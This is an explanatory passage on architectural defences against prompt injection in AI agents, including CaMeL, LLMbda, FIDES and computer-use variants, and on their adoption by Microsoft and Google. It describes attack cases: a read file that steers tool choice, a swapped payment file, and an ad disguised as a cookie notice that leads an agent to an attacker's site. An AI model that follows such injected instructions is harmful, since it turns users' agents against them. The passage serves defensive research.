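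CaMeL also checks its rules only when an action is about to run, so a program that lacks a required approval may do a lot of work before it fails. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before it runs. It converts the program into a map of every path it could take and uses a standard verification tool to look for a path that breaks a rule. In one example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the rule forbids disconnecting a computer from the network before the incident team has approved it. If the tool finds a path without the approval, it returns that path to the planning model, which can add the missing step. The check is deliberately cautious about loops, so it can reject safe programs.

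When a rule blocks an action, the system can ask the user to approve it. Willison warned in 2023 that users who see many such requests will learn to click "OK" without reading them, and Debenedetti and colleagues list the same problem among CaMeL's limitations.

Microsoft argues that tracking who may read each value reduces the number of requests. In its example, Alex's agent has read an email from Priya with confidential sales figures and another from Marco, who wants to know them. A reply based on both emails may go only to people who could read both:

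{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore needs approval to send the reply to Marco. If Priya had copied Marco on the original email, Marco would be in both sets and the agent could reply without asking.

Tags can also trigger unnecessary approval requests. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that, with the Agent Framework feature, once untrusted text enters an agent's context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless someone removes the text. An agent that reads one outside message early in the day might then need approval for every protected action that follows.

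### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Some tasks can't be planned in advance. If a user asks an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, nobody can list the steps before opening the file. In Garby and colleagues' tests, with the rules off, one planning model handled this by writing a loop that would run whichever tool the file named. An attacker could then use the file to choose the system's actions, even though the system was following its program exactly.

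Garby and colleagues offer a more controlled way to give a file this kind of authority. In LLMbda, a program can contain an "endorse" step, which marks an untrusted value as acceptable for a particular use. The planning model must write this step before it reads anything, so a person or a program can inspect it first. With rules always on, their agent completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with rules, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking origins can't prevent this, because the user told the agent to trust the file.

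Another approach is to plan one step at a time. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), calls the planning model again after each action but can hide untrusted results from it. They report a modest loss in completed tasks.

A planning model can also prepare for many possible situations in advance. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) did this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. One branch might close a cookie notice if the second model reports one.

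The defended agent reportedly keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, but this figure allows five attempts at each task. It is based on 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. The defended agent solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. Repeated attempts are a poor option when the task is to send an email or make a payment.

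The branching plans used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the full history to the planning model at every step.

More branches also give an attacker more opportunities. In one of Foerster and colleagues' attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The second model identifies the ad as a notice, the program clicks on it as planned, and the browser opens the attacker's website. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code did not reliably stop such attacks, nor did using another model to confirm what was on the screen.

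### Use in agent products

An August 2026 article in SC Media claimed that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern. It named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. The same passage appears in Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, which seems to predate Microsoft's announcement of 20 May 2026, so the claim may have been out of date by then.

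In that announcement, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. When a developer turns it on, FIDES by default replaces untrusted text with a variable name, and a second model without tools processes the text, much as Willison proposed. The framework is a toolkit for building agents, not a finished product. Microsoft also describes an experimental option in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, that tracks where information came from and checks some actions against rules. Users have to switch it on, and it doesn't yet cover all tools.

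Google's Chrome browser borrows part of the idea. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes a separate model, partly inspired by CaMeL and the two-model pattern, that can veto the browsing agent's actions. This model sees only a description of each proposed action, not the web page. But the model that plans the actions does read the page, which Parker acknowledges makes it vulnerable to prompt injection. According to Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*, its Gemini agent also reads outside material directly and relies on classifiers, link restrictions and a check on each action.

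No widely used agent product appears to run the full design by default. Microsoft's experimental feature comes closest, but a developer can turn off the setting that hides untrusted text from the main model.
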